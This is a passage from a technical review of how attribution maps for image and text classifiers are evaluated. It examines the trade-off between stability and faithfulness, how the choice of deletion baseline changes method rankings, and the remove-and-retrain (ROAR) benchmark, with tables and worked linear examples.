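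The improvement for IGOS assumes that the two scores have equal weight, which is only a convention. Its insertion score improves by 0.052 and its deletion score worsens by 0.011, so the gain would become a loss only if deletion counted about five times as much as insertion. A likely cause of the gain is that IGOS highlights small areas, which averaging over noisy copies should spread out, and spread-out maps tend to score better on insertion. If so, the higher score is weak evidence that the map describes VGG16 more accurately.

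In the comparison by Kasmi and colleagues, SmoothGrad showed the opposite pattern, scoring better on deletion and worse on insertion. An author who reported only one of the two scores could find a trade-off in either data set, or none, depending on which score they chose.

The deletion result for RISE is the best evidence of a trade-off. Extra masks should make a RISE map more accurate, yet its deletion score worsens from 0.155 to 0.177. Averaging over noisy images seems to harm this score more than the extra masks improve it. However, the table has no margins of error, so we can't tell from it whether gaps of this size exceed the noise in the scores. The stability figures also come from networks other than VGG16.

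### Scores on noisy images

The paper adds "robust" versions of the scores. To compute robust insertion, an evaluator keeps the attribution map fixed, adds fresh noise to the image, runs the insertion test on the noisy image, and averages over ten such draws. Writing $M$ for the map, $I$ for the image, $n$ for the noise and $f_c$ for the model's score for class $c$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{RI}(M,I) = \mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\frac{1}{f_c(I+n)}\int_0^1 f_c\big((I+n)^{M+}_{q}\big)\,dq\right]$$

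where $(I+n)^{M+}_{q}$ is the noisy image with only the top-ranked fraction $q$ of its pixels present. Robust deletion is the same average for the deletion test. The results for the same three methods on VGG16 are:

| Test noise | Method | Robust insertion | Robust deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ScoreCAM | 0.943 → 1.292 | 0.404 → 0.428 | 0.539 → 0.864 |
| Normal | RISE | 0.863 → 1.296 | 0.485 → 0.450 | 0.378 → 0.846 |
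| Normal | IGOS | 0.415 → 0.506 | 0.164 → 0.225 | 0.251 → 0.281 |
| Uniform | ScoreCAM | 0.619 → 0.772 | 0.207 → 0.202 | 0.412 → 0.569 |
| Uniform | RISE | 0.474 → 0.660 | 0.162 → 0.265 | 0.312 → 0.396 |
| Uniform | IGOS | 0.329 → 0.430 | 0.093 → 0.095 | 0.236 → 0.334 |

The combined score now rises in all six rows. For ScoreCAM, stabilising lowers the score by 7 percent on clean images but raises it by 60 percent under normal noise. Robust deletion worsens in four of the six rows, so the reversal comes almost entirely from insertion. Under normal noise, stabilising worsens robust deletion for ScoreCAM and improves it for RISE, but under uniform noise it does the opposite.

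Robust insertion exceeds 1 when the model's average score along the curve is higher than its score for the complete noisy image. The likely cause is the division by $f_c(I+n)$, which becomes very small when noise ruins the prediction. A half-restored image also contains less noise than the complete one, because the pixels not yet restored have none, so the model may recognise it more easily.

Dividing both maps' scores on an image by the same number doesn't change which map does better on that image, but it can change which images dominate the average. Suppose the model gives one noisy image a score of 0.8, and the curves average 0.48 for the ordinary map and 0.40 for the stabilised one. It gives a second noisy image a score of only 0.05, and the curves average 0.05 for the ordinary map and 0.10 for the stabilised one. Without division, the ordinary map does better on average, with 0.265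 against 0.25. When each curve average is divided by the model's score for that image, the stabilised map does better, with 1.25 against 0.80, because dividing by 0.05 gives the second image much more weight.

The deletion scores suggest that something like this happened under normal noise. The score for the ordinary ScoreCAM map rises from 0.144 on clean images to 0.404 on noisy ones, and the score for the ordinary RISE map rises from 0.155 to 0.485. It is hard to see why adding noise would make a model respond about three times as strongly to partly deleted images, but small divisors would inflate the scores in this way.

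The strength of the noise is unclear. For normal noise, the table caption gives N(0, 0.1), but the text gives N(0, 1). For the results listed here as uniform, the text gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1, but the caption again gives N(0, 0.1). The two tables report different scores for the same maps, so N(0, 0.1) cannot be right for both.

The stability tests suggest that the second number in N(0, 0.01) is a variance, because this noise disturbs the ordinary IGOS and ScoreCAM maps more than uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 does. The standard deviation would then be 0.1 for N(0, 0.01), 0.32 for N(0, 0.1) and 1 for N(0, 1). The last two are heavy noise if pixel values run from 0 to 1. MeTFA assumes that the noise hardly changes the model's output, and a test in which scores triple probably violates that assumption.

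Under uniform noise, the deletion scores of the ordinary RISE and IGOS maps stay close to their clean values, so division should matter less. The MeTFA maps still have higher robust insertion for all three methods. Small divisors may exaggerate the reversal but probably do not account for all of it.

### Why the sign changes

*Is your explanation stable?* suggests that ordinary maps score well on clean images because they overfit "non-robust features or artifacts". A non-robust feature is a pattern that affects the classifier's output but loses its effect under slight noise. Averaging over noisy copies would rank such patterns lower, which would reduce the scores on the clean image and raise them on noisy ones.

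Even if this is what happens, it does not show that the stabilised map is more faithful. If VGG16 relies on a fragile texture in a photograph, a faithful explanation of that prediction should show the texture. A map that omits it explains this prediction less well, even though it is a better guide to nearby images. But if a map scores well because of an artifact of how the model reacts to blanked pixels, it is a poor guide to the original photograph. Neither set of scores can distinguish a fragile texture the model relies on from such an artifact.

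The non-robust-features account also implies that, once noise has disabled the fragile features, removing the pixels MeTFA ranks highest should hurt the model more than removing those the ordinary map ranks highest. In four of the six comparisons, it hurts the model less. The robust insertion results therefore support the account, but the robust deletion results on the whole do not.

The new scores may favour MeTFA by design, because they use noisy images to test a map that was itself averaged over noisy images. However, the maps do not seem to be fitted to one particular noise distribution. MeTFA used uniform noise to build them, yet the combined score rises more under normal test noise than under uniform noise for ScoreCAM (60 versus 38 percent) and RISE (124 versus 27 percent). Only IGOS gains more when the noise matches.

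The broader objection is stronger. Both kinds of noise alter each pixel independently, and a map averaged over a neighbourhood of the image should do well on a score averaged over a similar neighbourhood, as smoothed gradients did on infidelity with wide perturbations. Brightness changes would have been a more independent test, but the paper uses them to measure stability and not to compute the robust scores. Another useful control would be to blur an ordinary map. If blurring raised robust insertion just as much, the gain would come from the map's smoothness rather than from robust features.

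### Text and segmentation

On text, MeTFA improves even the ordinary scores. The test used LEMNA, an attribution method for networks that read text word by word, on a classifier of toxic comments. The noise replaced each word with a synonym half the time. With 500 random samples per LEMNA explanation, MeTFA reduced the variation in the word scores from 0.153 to 0.055, while a plain average reduced it to 0.067.

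Deleting MeTFA's top-ranked words lowered the classifier's score more than deleting LEMNA's own. MeTFA's words also did better when the evaluator kept only those words or inserted them into another comment. These advantages held with and without synonym noise. LEMNA, like RISE, relies on random sampling, so averaging may have removed errors that made its explanations both unstable and inaccurate. There is no reason to expect a trade-off when instability comes from such errors.

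Another experiment used semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The attribution method GridSaliency marks the surroundings that a model needs to recognise an object, such as the bicycle under a rider. MeTFA kept only the pixels whose scores were significantly above a threshold across noisy copies of the image. The faithfulness score measured how much of the segmentation was preserved in noisy images when only the object and the marked surroundings remained.

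| Class | Marked area, relative to GridSaliency | Faithfulness, relative to GridSaliency |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2% | 99.8% |
| Rider | 40% | 99.0% |
| Car | 8% | 99.2% |

The discarded surroundings were evidently unnecessary for these segmentations. But the test always keeps the object, and for trees a map that marked nothing might have scored almost as well. A map's score drops when it leaves out something the segmentation depends on, but not when it includes something unnecessary, so the much smaller maps could not have scored higher for being more precise.

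Segmentation can also produce a conflict between whole families of methods. Gradient maps can be more stable than maps made by blanking regions, yet score worse on deletion and better on insertion. Deletion then suggests a trade-off between stability and faithfulness, while by insertion the more stable maps are also more faithful.

### A different kind of stability

In *SAM*, a paper often cited by writers on the trade-off, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) kept the image fixed and measured how much the maps changed when they varied the attribution method's random seeds, patch sizes and sample counts. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small malicious changes to the image.

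SmoothGrad maps depended on both of the method's settings, the number of noisy copies and the noise level. When the number of copies rose from the default of 50 to between 100 and 800, the new maps had an average structural similarity to the default map of 0.79 for ResNet-50 and 0.64 for GoogLeNet, where 1 means identical. This part of the variation is sampling error, and more copies will reduce it. The noise level is a substantive choice because it determines how wide a neighbourhood around the input the map describes.

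Bansal and colleagues also warn that smoothing can mislead. As the number of noisy copies grew, the SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradients of the robust ResNet-50. Similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4, from 0.24 to roughly 0.33, so the maps were still far from identical. The trend fits the fact that SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model, since training against small input changes also makes a model smoother. A user might wrongly conclude that the ordinary network is as robust as the robust one. The similarity between two models' maps also does not measure how well either map describes its own model.

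Testing the trade-off would require deletion or insertion scores for both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the same network. Bansal and colleagues report these scores for SmoothGrad but not for the plain gradient. Across networks, SmoothGrad's maps are more consistent for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one (0.98 against 0.79), with better insertion scores (0.275 against 0.201) but worse deletion scores (0.305 against 0.234). The sign of the relationship between consistency and faithfulness again depends on the score used. Neither comparison isolates the effect of stability, because the two networks respond differently to missing pixels.

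Their figures also allow a comparison they do not make, between methods on one network. Besides SmoothGrad, the comparison covers the sliding patch (which blanks one square at a time), Meaningful Perturbation (which searches for a small area to blur) and LIME (which blanks random groups of image segments and fits a linear model to the results). Similarity here means how alike the maps stay when the setting in brackets changes.

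| Method | ResNet-50: similarity | Deletion | Insertion | GoogLeNet: similarity | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch (size ±1 pixel) | 0.96 | 0.258 | 0.596 | 0.92 | 0.162 | 0.506 |
| SmoothGrad (number of copies) | 0.79 | 0.234 | 0.201 | 0.64 | 0.209 | 0.163 |
| Meaningful Perturbation (seed) | 0.72 | 0.206 | 0.618 | 0.74 | 0.128 | 0.535 |
| LIME (seed) | 0.56 | 0.180 | 0.722 | 0.59 | 0.135 | 0.584 |

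On ResNet-50, deletion scores show a perfect trade-off, with more consistent methods always scoring worse. On GoogLeNet, the rank correlation between consistency and deletion score is exactly zero, and Meaningful Perturbation beats LIME on both measures. LIME has the best insertion score and SmoothGrad the worst on both networks.

Even the perfect ordering on ResNet-50 is poor evidence that stability reduces faithfulness. The four methods differ in much more than stability, and changing the patch size by one pixel is a milder test of stability than changing the random seed. When patch sizes range from 5 to 53 pixels, the sliding patch's similarity drops to 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.62 on GoogLeNet, where it becomes less consistent than SmoothGrad.

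## How the replacement value decides which method wins

Most of the deletion and insertion results so far come from studies that used a single baseline for each score. Picard and colleagues changed only the baseline, keeping the network and the attributions fixed, and found that deletion ranked the attribution methods differently from one baseline to the next. Whether such a ranking suggests a trade-off can therefore depend on the baseline.

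### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. To compare deletion with insertion, they used 14,000 explanations and 11 baselines:

| Kind of baseline | Replacement for the removed pixels |
|---|---|
| One colour | zero, a random colour, the data set's mean, the data set's median, the image's own mean |
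| Noise | uniform between 0 and 1, or normal with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Shuffling | pixels from anywhere in the image, or from nearby |
| Frequencies | the image with its frequency magnitudes scrambled, or its phases |

On the ResNet50, the deletion ranking changed strongly with the baseline, while the insertion ranking changed much less. A repeat of the test used a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking was as unreliable as before, and the insertion ranking depended on the baseline more than it had on the ResNet50.

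Picard and colleagues plot these rankings without reporting rank correlations or margins of error, so some changes in rank may be swaps between methods with almost equal scores.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images under 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling removed areas, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet50. Across these set-ups, removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23.

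The replacement value affected which method ranked first. Among three well-known methods, Integrated Gradients came first when Blücher and colleagues removed the most important patches first and filled the gaps from random training images. It came last when they filled the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates a plausible continuation of the surrounding picture. When they removed the least important patches first, Integrated Gradients came last with the training images and first with the diffusion model.

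### A linear model with two features

The same reversal occurs in a model simple enough to work out by hand, $f = 3a + b$. At the input $a = 0.2$, $b = 1$, the output is 1.6. The gradient is (3, 1) at every input, so it is perfectly stable. Gradient times input is (0.6, 1.0) here but changes with the input, and its max-sensitivity is 0.3 at a radius of 0.1. The gradient ranks $a$ first, while gradient times input ranks $b$ first.

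| Baseline | Deletion curve, gradient order | Deletion curve, gradient times input order | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6, 1.0, 0 | 1.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.9 against 0.7 |
| −1 | 1.6, −2, −4 | 1.6, −0.4, −4 | −1.6 against −0.8 |

With a baseline of 0, the stable attribution has the larger area and so looks less faithful, as expected if there is a trade-off. With a baseline of −1, it looks more faithful and the trade-off disappears. Many image networks take pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, so a baseline of 0 turns removed pixels grey and a baseline of −1 turns them black.

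In any linear model, replacing feature $i$ with a baseline value $v_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - v_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The deletion score is best when the evaluator removes features in descending order of this quantity. In the illustration, with one baseline for both features, the two orders tie at −0.2. The gradient order wins below that value and the other order wins above it.

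Stability does not affect this result. A third attribution, the gradient times the distance from a baseline of −1, gives (3.6, 2.0). It is exactly as unstable as gradient times input but ranks the features in the same order as the gradient, so it gets the same deletion score as the gradient under every baseline. For a linear model, deletion tests whether an attribution's ranking fits the evaluator's baseline.

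In the first of their two propositions about linear models, Picard and colleagues correctly state that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible deletion score when the baseline is zero, because all four rank the features by $w_i x_i$.

The second is that if the evaluator adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the removed features, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which coincide for a linear model, are optimal. This proposition has the wrong sign. If the noise has mean $m$ and the evaluator removes features in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the expected sum of the outputs along the deletion curve is

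$$d\,f(x) + m\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

The features removed first get the largest multipliers in the sum. Noise between 0 and 1 has a mean of +1/2, so the sum is lowest when the features with the smallest weights are removed first. The gradient order removes the features with the largest weights first, which is the worst possible order. In the illustration, the expected curve is 1.6, 3.1, 3.6 for the gradient order and 1.6, 2.1, 3.6 for the smallest-first order.

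The proof of the first proposition misuses an inequality in the same way, but a missing minus sign cancels the mistake. The second proposition becomes true if the noise has a negative mean. For example, with noise between −1 and 0, the curves are 1.6, 0.1, −0.4 for the gradient order and 1.6, 1.1, −0.4 for the other order, so the gradient wins. With zero-mean noise, all orders tie.

The correction doesn't change the broader conclusion that the baseline determines the best method even for a linear model. But the second proposition doesn't apply to the noise baselines in the experiments, which replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. In a linear model, replacing a feature with noise has the same expected effect as replacing it with the noise's mean. The best methods under normal noise with mean 0 would then be the same as under a baseline of zero.

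### Why insertion rankings are steadier

For a linear model with a fixed baseline, the order that is best for deletion is also best for insertion. Insertion should therefore depend on the baseline as much as deletion does, but on the ResNet50 it depended on it less. Picard and colleagues attribute this to insertion's starting image, which is far from anything in the training data. On this account, the methods that score well are those whose top-ranked pixels make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline.

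Picard and colleagues adapted their nearest-neighbour distance from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). It is the distance from an image to its $k$-th closest training image, measured between activations in the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. The original method flags an image as out of distribution if this distance exceeds a threshold. Picard and colleagues set $k$ to 1 and tracked the distance at each step of deletion and insertion.

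Picard and colleagues then marked the steps in which 80 percent of each score accumulates. For insertion, the inputs at those steps were mostly out of distribution. For deletion, the same share came from fewer steps, with inputs that were mostly in distribution. They conclude that 80 percent of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution data, but they chose the 80 percent cut-off themselves and give no distance at which an input counts as out of distribution. Their evidence therefore supports the contrast between the two scores better than it supports the exact figure.

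Part of the contrast follows from the shapes of the curves. Suppose the output falls as $e^{-10q}$ when a fraction $q$ of the pixels is gone, and the insertion curve is the mirror image, $1 - e^{-10q}$. Deletion then accumulates 80 percent of its area in the first 16 percent of the steps, while the image is nearly intact. Insertion takes 82 percent of the steps to accumulate the same share, and throughout those steps at least 18 percent of the pixels are still baseline. A better attribution makes the insertion curve level off earlier, so more of its area comes from incomplete images.

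The share of the area is also an imperfect measure for judging a ranking. If all methods reach the same plateau, it adds the same area to each score and cannot affect their order. Insertion curves are likely to differ most in the early steps, when almost all of the image is still baseline. The ranking may therefore depend on even stranger inputs than one would expect from the 80 percent figure.

Insertion's consistency across baselines is weak evidence that it measures faithfulness, since a score can be consistent because it keeps measuring the same irrelevant thing. The ViT results fit this account if transformers are less affected by blank patches, but Picard and colleagues only briefly conjecture that the architecture and training explain the difference.

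### Removing information or staying in distribution

Picard and colleagues ask two things of a baseline. It should remove the information in the pixels it replaces, and it should keep the image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the network's raw class scores shrink as the baseline takes over the image. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also pushed images out of distribution faster, and none did well on both. (Retraining or fine-tuning the network on images with missing pixels is another way to make such images familiar.)

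Generative models can fill a deleted region with realistic content, but Picard and colleagues argue that this can penalise a faithful attribution. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, so a faithful attribution ranks the snow first. When the evaluator deletes the snow, the generative model paints new snow in its place and the classifier's score barely falls, which gives the faithful attribution a poor deletion score. They also show a diffusion model restoring much the same content after two very different masks, one of them random, so the two corresponding attributions would get similar deletion scores.

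Blücher and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that images filled in by a diffusion model are the most reliable to test on. They removed random patches and recorded how much of the output for the original class remained. Diffusion filling preserved the most, and its results closely matched those of a ViT that skips the missing patches. The preserved output is weak evidence because, as the husky example shows, the output also stays high if the diffusion model restores the information the test was supposed to remove. The match with the ViT is better evidence, because skipping a patch puts nothing in its place.

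Their comparison of two ResNet50s supports a different point by Picard and colleagues, that a good baseline depends on the model. The two networks have the same architecture but were trained differently. When the evaluator covered patches with the mean colour, the standard version soon stopped predicting the correct class, while the other still recognised heavily covered images with confidence. An image that looks strange to a person may therefore cause no problems for a particular network.

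Picard and colleagues propose computing a baseline image for each network. They start from the average frequency magnitudes $r$ of the data set, which gives the image the texture statistics of photographs, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$ until the activations of the penultimate layer are as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\|\,(f_\ell \circ \mathcal{F}^{-1})(r e^{i\varphi})\,\big\|_2^2$$

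Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer. If the activations reach zero, the class scores equal the constants of the final layer and contain nothing from the image. The resulting images differ greatly across the nine networks that Picard and colleagues show. On the ResNet50, this baseline removed information more efficiently than existing ones while keeping the inputs closer to the training data.

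This result is weaker than it looks, because both measures and the optimisation target come from the network's penultimate layer. Zero activations guarantee low class scores, and they also limit the distance to the nearest training example to the length of the shortest activation vector in the training set. An image can therefore count as familiar even if it looks unlike anything in the training data. This limit applies only to raw activations, because the original distance method first scales each vector to length one, which is impossible for a vector of zeros.

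The optimisation also applies only to the image made entirely of baseline. Most of the deletion score comes from different inputs, photographs with a few patches of baseline. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation does not always find the best image.

Requiring zero output does not determine a unique baseline either. In the illustration, the baselines (0, 0) and (−1, 3) both give an output of 0. The first favours gradient times input. The second favours the gradient, with deletion curves of 1.6, −2, 0 for the gradient order and 1.6, 3.6, 0 for the other. A deep network has far more pixels than penultimate activations, so many such images may exist. Picard and colleagues did not include the new baseline among the 11 in their ranking experiment, so its effect on the rankings is unknown.

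### Combining the two scores

Blücher and colleagues proposed a cure that requires no better baseline. They call it the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUC}(\text{least important first}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{most important first})$$

The area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first, equals insertion minus deletion if both use the same baseline. Suppose a random ordering gives an area of 0.8. Removing the most important patches first can improve on it by up to 0.8, but removing the least important first can improve on it by only 0.2. A harsher baseline that lowers the random area to 0.2 reverses these limits. Each score alone therefore separates good methods from bad ones only under some baselines, whereas the random area cancels out in the difference.

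Across the 40 set-ups, the combined score produced just 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Its values also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, the variance across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate scores.

In the illustration, the winner still changes with the baseline when deletion and insertion are combined. With a baseline of 0, the combined score is −0.2 for the gradient and 0.2 for gradient times input. With a baseline of −1, it is 0.8 for the gradient and −0.8 for gradient times input. The combined score gives the same winner as deletion alone because deletion and insertion always agree on the better order in a linear model. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of how harsh a baseline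 is, but not the effect of which features it alters most.

Picard and colleagues tested the combined score on the ResNet50 with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking still depended on the baseline. They write in the main text that combining the scores doesn't entirely solve the problem, but in an appendix they call the combined score as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had tested too few baselines that remove much information. The results may also differ because 12 methods can change places in many more ways than six. Without rank correlations from both studies, we cannot say how much of the improvement remains in Picard and colleagues' test.

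On the standard ResNet50, with gaps filled from the surrounding pixels, Blücher and colleagues also found that smoothing (averaging over noisy copies of the image) raised the combined score of the absolute gradient from 0.25 to 0.30 but lowered that of Integrated Gradients from 0.23 to 0.12. They did not measure stability. If smoothing made both maps more stable, as it usually does, the score would show a trade-off between stability and faithfulness for Integrated Gradients but not for the gradient.

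The results for Shapley values confirm that an attribution scores better when it uses the evaluator's baseline. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features, so it needs its own baseline. The combined score was 0.47 when that baseline matched the test's and 0.40 when it was the mean colour instead. Even the mismatched version beat LRP, which scored 0.35, so a large difference between methods can outweigh the advantage of a matching baseline.

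### Which rankings survive a change of baseline

An earlier remedy discounts unfamiliar inputs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the model's output at each deletion step by a familiarity score, which is 1 for the original image and 0 for a fully grey one. It compares RISE with a version that builds its maps using the same familiarity scores. On the Pascal VOC photographs with a ResNet50, the original RISE did better on ordinary deletion (0.187 against 0.212, where lower is better), but the new version did better on the adjusted score (0.083 against 0.120).

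The adjustment also has a flaw, because multiplying the model's output by a low familiarity lowers the area and so improves the score. Suppose two orderings both leave the output at 0.5 halfway through, but one produces an image with a familiarity of 0.2 and the other an image with a familiarity of 0.8. They contribute 0.1 and 0.4, so the ordering that produces the less familiar image looks more faithful.

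Studies from 2026 still find that results depend on the replacement value. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces an attribution method for the image network VMamba. The method beat its closest rival on both versions of the network when the evaluator replaced pixels with the mean colour, but not consistently when the evaluator blurred them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) examined classifiers of breast MRI scans. When the evaluator replaced pixels with a fixed intensity, the attribution methods scored close to random masking. Leaving the image unchanged and making the network's attention mechanism ignore the removed areas separated the methods more clearly.

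Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) present some contrary evidence in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They trained a small network, Ra-NEM, to produce attributions with good insertion and deletion scores, and tested three methods on the image network ConvNeXt with three baselines. The first three columns below use the same baseline for insertion and deletion. The last column comes from their main results and uses the customary pair of different baselines.

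| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Blur for insertion, zero for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

The scores are insertion minus deletion. Møller and colleagues conclude from the first three columns that the ranking is stable. Ra-NEM has the highest score in every column, though its training used the same three kinds of baseline. But Integrated Gradients, which is last in the first three columns, overtakes RISE in the fourth. A large lead can therefore survive a change of baseline, but the order of the other two methods depends on which baseline is used.

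The main results also include a measure of stability, the average change in an attribution under small changes to the input. Averaged over four networks, the more stable of the nine methods are also the more faithful, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On the individual networks, the correlation ranges from about 0.4 to 0.8. This is the opposite of the trade-off that deletion alone showed for the four methods that Bansal and colleagues tested on a ResNet-50. Møller and colleagues computed these correlations with one pair of baselines and did not report how they change with others.

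## Retraining the model to avoid unfamiliar inputs

Changing the baseline can change the ranking of attribution methods partly because the model never saw images with missing pixels during training. ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by training a new model on such images. Under ROAR, SmoothGrad did worse than random guessing, while two closely related methods did far better. Later work traced part of this result to how ROAR fills in the missing pixels.

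### How ROAR works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.7 percent of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent of the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on altered photographs reached 63.5 percent on them. Most of the first model's drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on, since the remaining pixels held enough information to classify most of them.

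ROAR applies the same idea to attributions:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as a more faithful attribution.
5. Repeat the training five times, average the results, and compare them with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

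Hooker and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food-101 (75,750 photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds). They tested 18 attribution methods and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. This took 540 altered data sets and, with five runs on each, 2,700 trained networks, which requires computing power that few research groups have. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) left out ImageNet for this reason and used the small images of CIFAR-10 instead.

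### Three ways to average the same gradients

Hooker and colleagues compared three ways of combining the gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad takes their mean, SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table gives the retrained model's accuracy. Accuracy on intact images was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 50% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
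|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Gradient | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 33.0 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 33.2 | 9.2 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

Removing the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced accuracy by less than two points on either data set. By ROAR's standard, SmoothGrad is worse than the raw gradient, which is worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do much better than random.

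The result varies by method. Averaging improved guided backpropagation at every removal level on both data sets, and the averaged version also beat the random ranking with 10 or 30 percent of the pixels removed.

The reverse test helps to explain SmoothGrad's poor result. Removing the top 90 percent leaves the lowest-ranked 10 percent, so the two tests together show how much a new model can learn from each end of a ranking. On Birdsnap, the accuracies were:

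| Ranking | Only the highest-ranked 10% kept | Only the lowest-ranked 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Gradient | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 55.0 | 9.2 |

The pixels SmoothGrad ranks highest and lowest are both highly informative, probably because its scores have signs. The lowest-ranked pixels have the most negative gradients, which may matter to the classifier as much as the most positive ones. Squaring moves both kinds to the top of the ranking. However, Hooker and colleagues found that squaring without averaging made the raw maps only slightly better than random, so signs are not the whole explanation.

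When only the highest-ranked pixels are kept, SmoothGrad scores seven points better than the raw gradient, and SmoothGrad-Squared scores slightly worse. Hooker and colleagues consider this reverse test less able to distinguish between methods because most of them score within a narrow range. Still, the comparison between smoothed and raw gradients reverses when the top-ranked pixels are kept instead of removed, as it did between deletion and insertion.

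The three averages are related. If $g$ is a pixel's gradient on a noisy copy, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad, and VarGrad measures the variation that SmoothGrad averages away. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 3 on half of the noisy copies and −3 on the other half, while another has a gradient of 1 on all of them. SmoothGrad gives the two pixels scores of 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0.

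ROAR can therefore count against smoothing even though smoothing lowered infidelity. Infidelity measures how well the signed scores predict the original model's output after a perturbation. For a large perturbation, 0 may be a good prediction for the first pixel, because its positive and negative slopes cancel. ROAR tests whether a new model can still learn the classes without the top-ranked pixels. A pixel may well carry information about the class if the classifier responds strongly to it in both directions.

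SmoothGrad and VarGrad average different properties of the gradient over the same noisy copies of the input. With enough copies, both change gradually as the input changes, so the gap between them also doesn't look like a result of trading faithfulness for stability.

### The new model may use different features

ROAR never tests the model the attribution was meant to explain. Suppose a lender's data list income in both dollars and euros, and the lender's model uses only the dollar column. A correct attribution ranks the dollar column first. When the evaluator removes that column and retrains, the new model uses the euro column and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

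Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest testing several removal levels, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone. But the drop does not show which copy the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as indicating which features are key to a data set more than which are key to a particular model.

The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining also illustrates the problem. They generated 16 features from the formula

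$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so the other 12 features contain nothing but noise. All 16 share the noise term $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 noise features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

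They conclude that deletion is misleading here and ROAR is correct. But the original linear model does use the 12 noise features. With enough data, its weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

which is generally nonzero for all 16 features. The model uses the 12 to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing them disables this correction, and the retrained model learns to do without it. Deletion thus correctly detects that the original model depends on these features, while ROAR correctly detects that a new model does not need them. For judging faithfulness to the original model, the deletion result is the relevant one.

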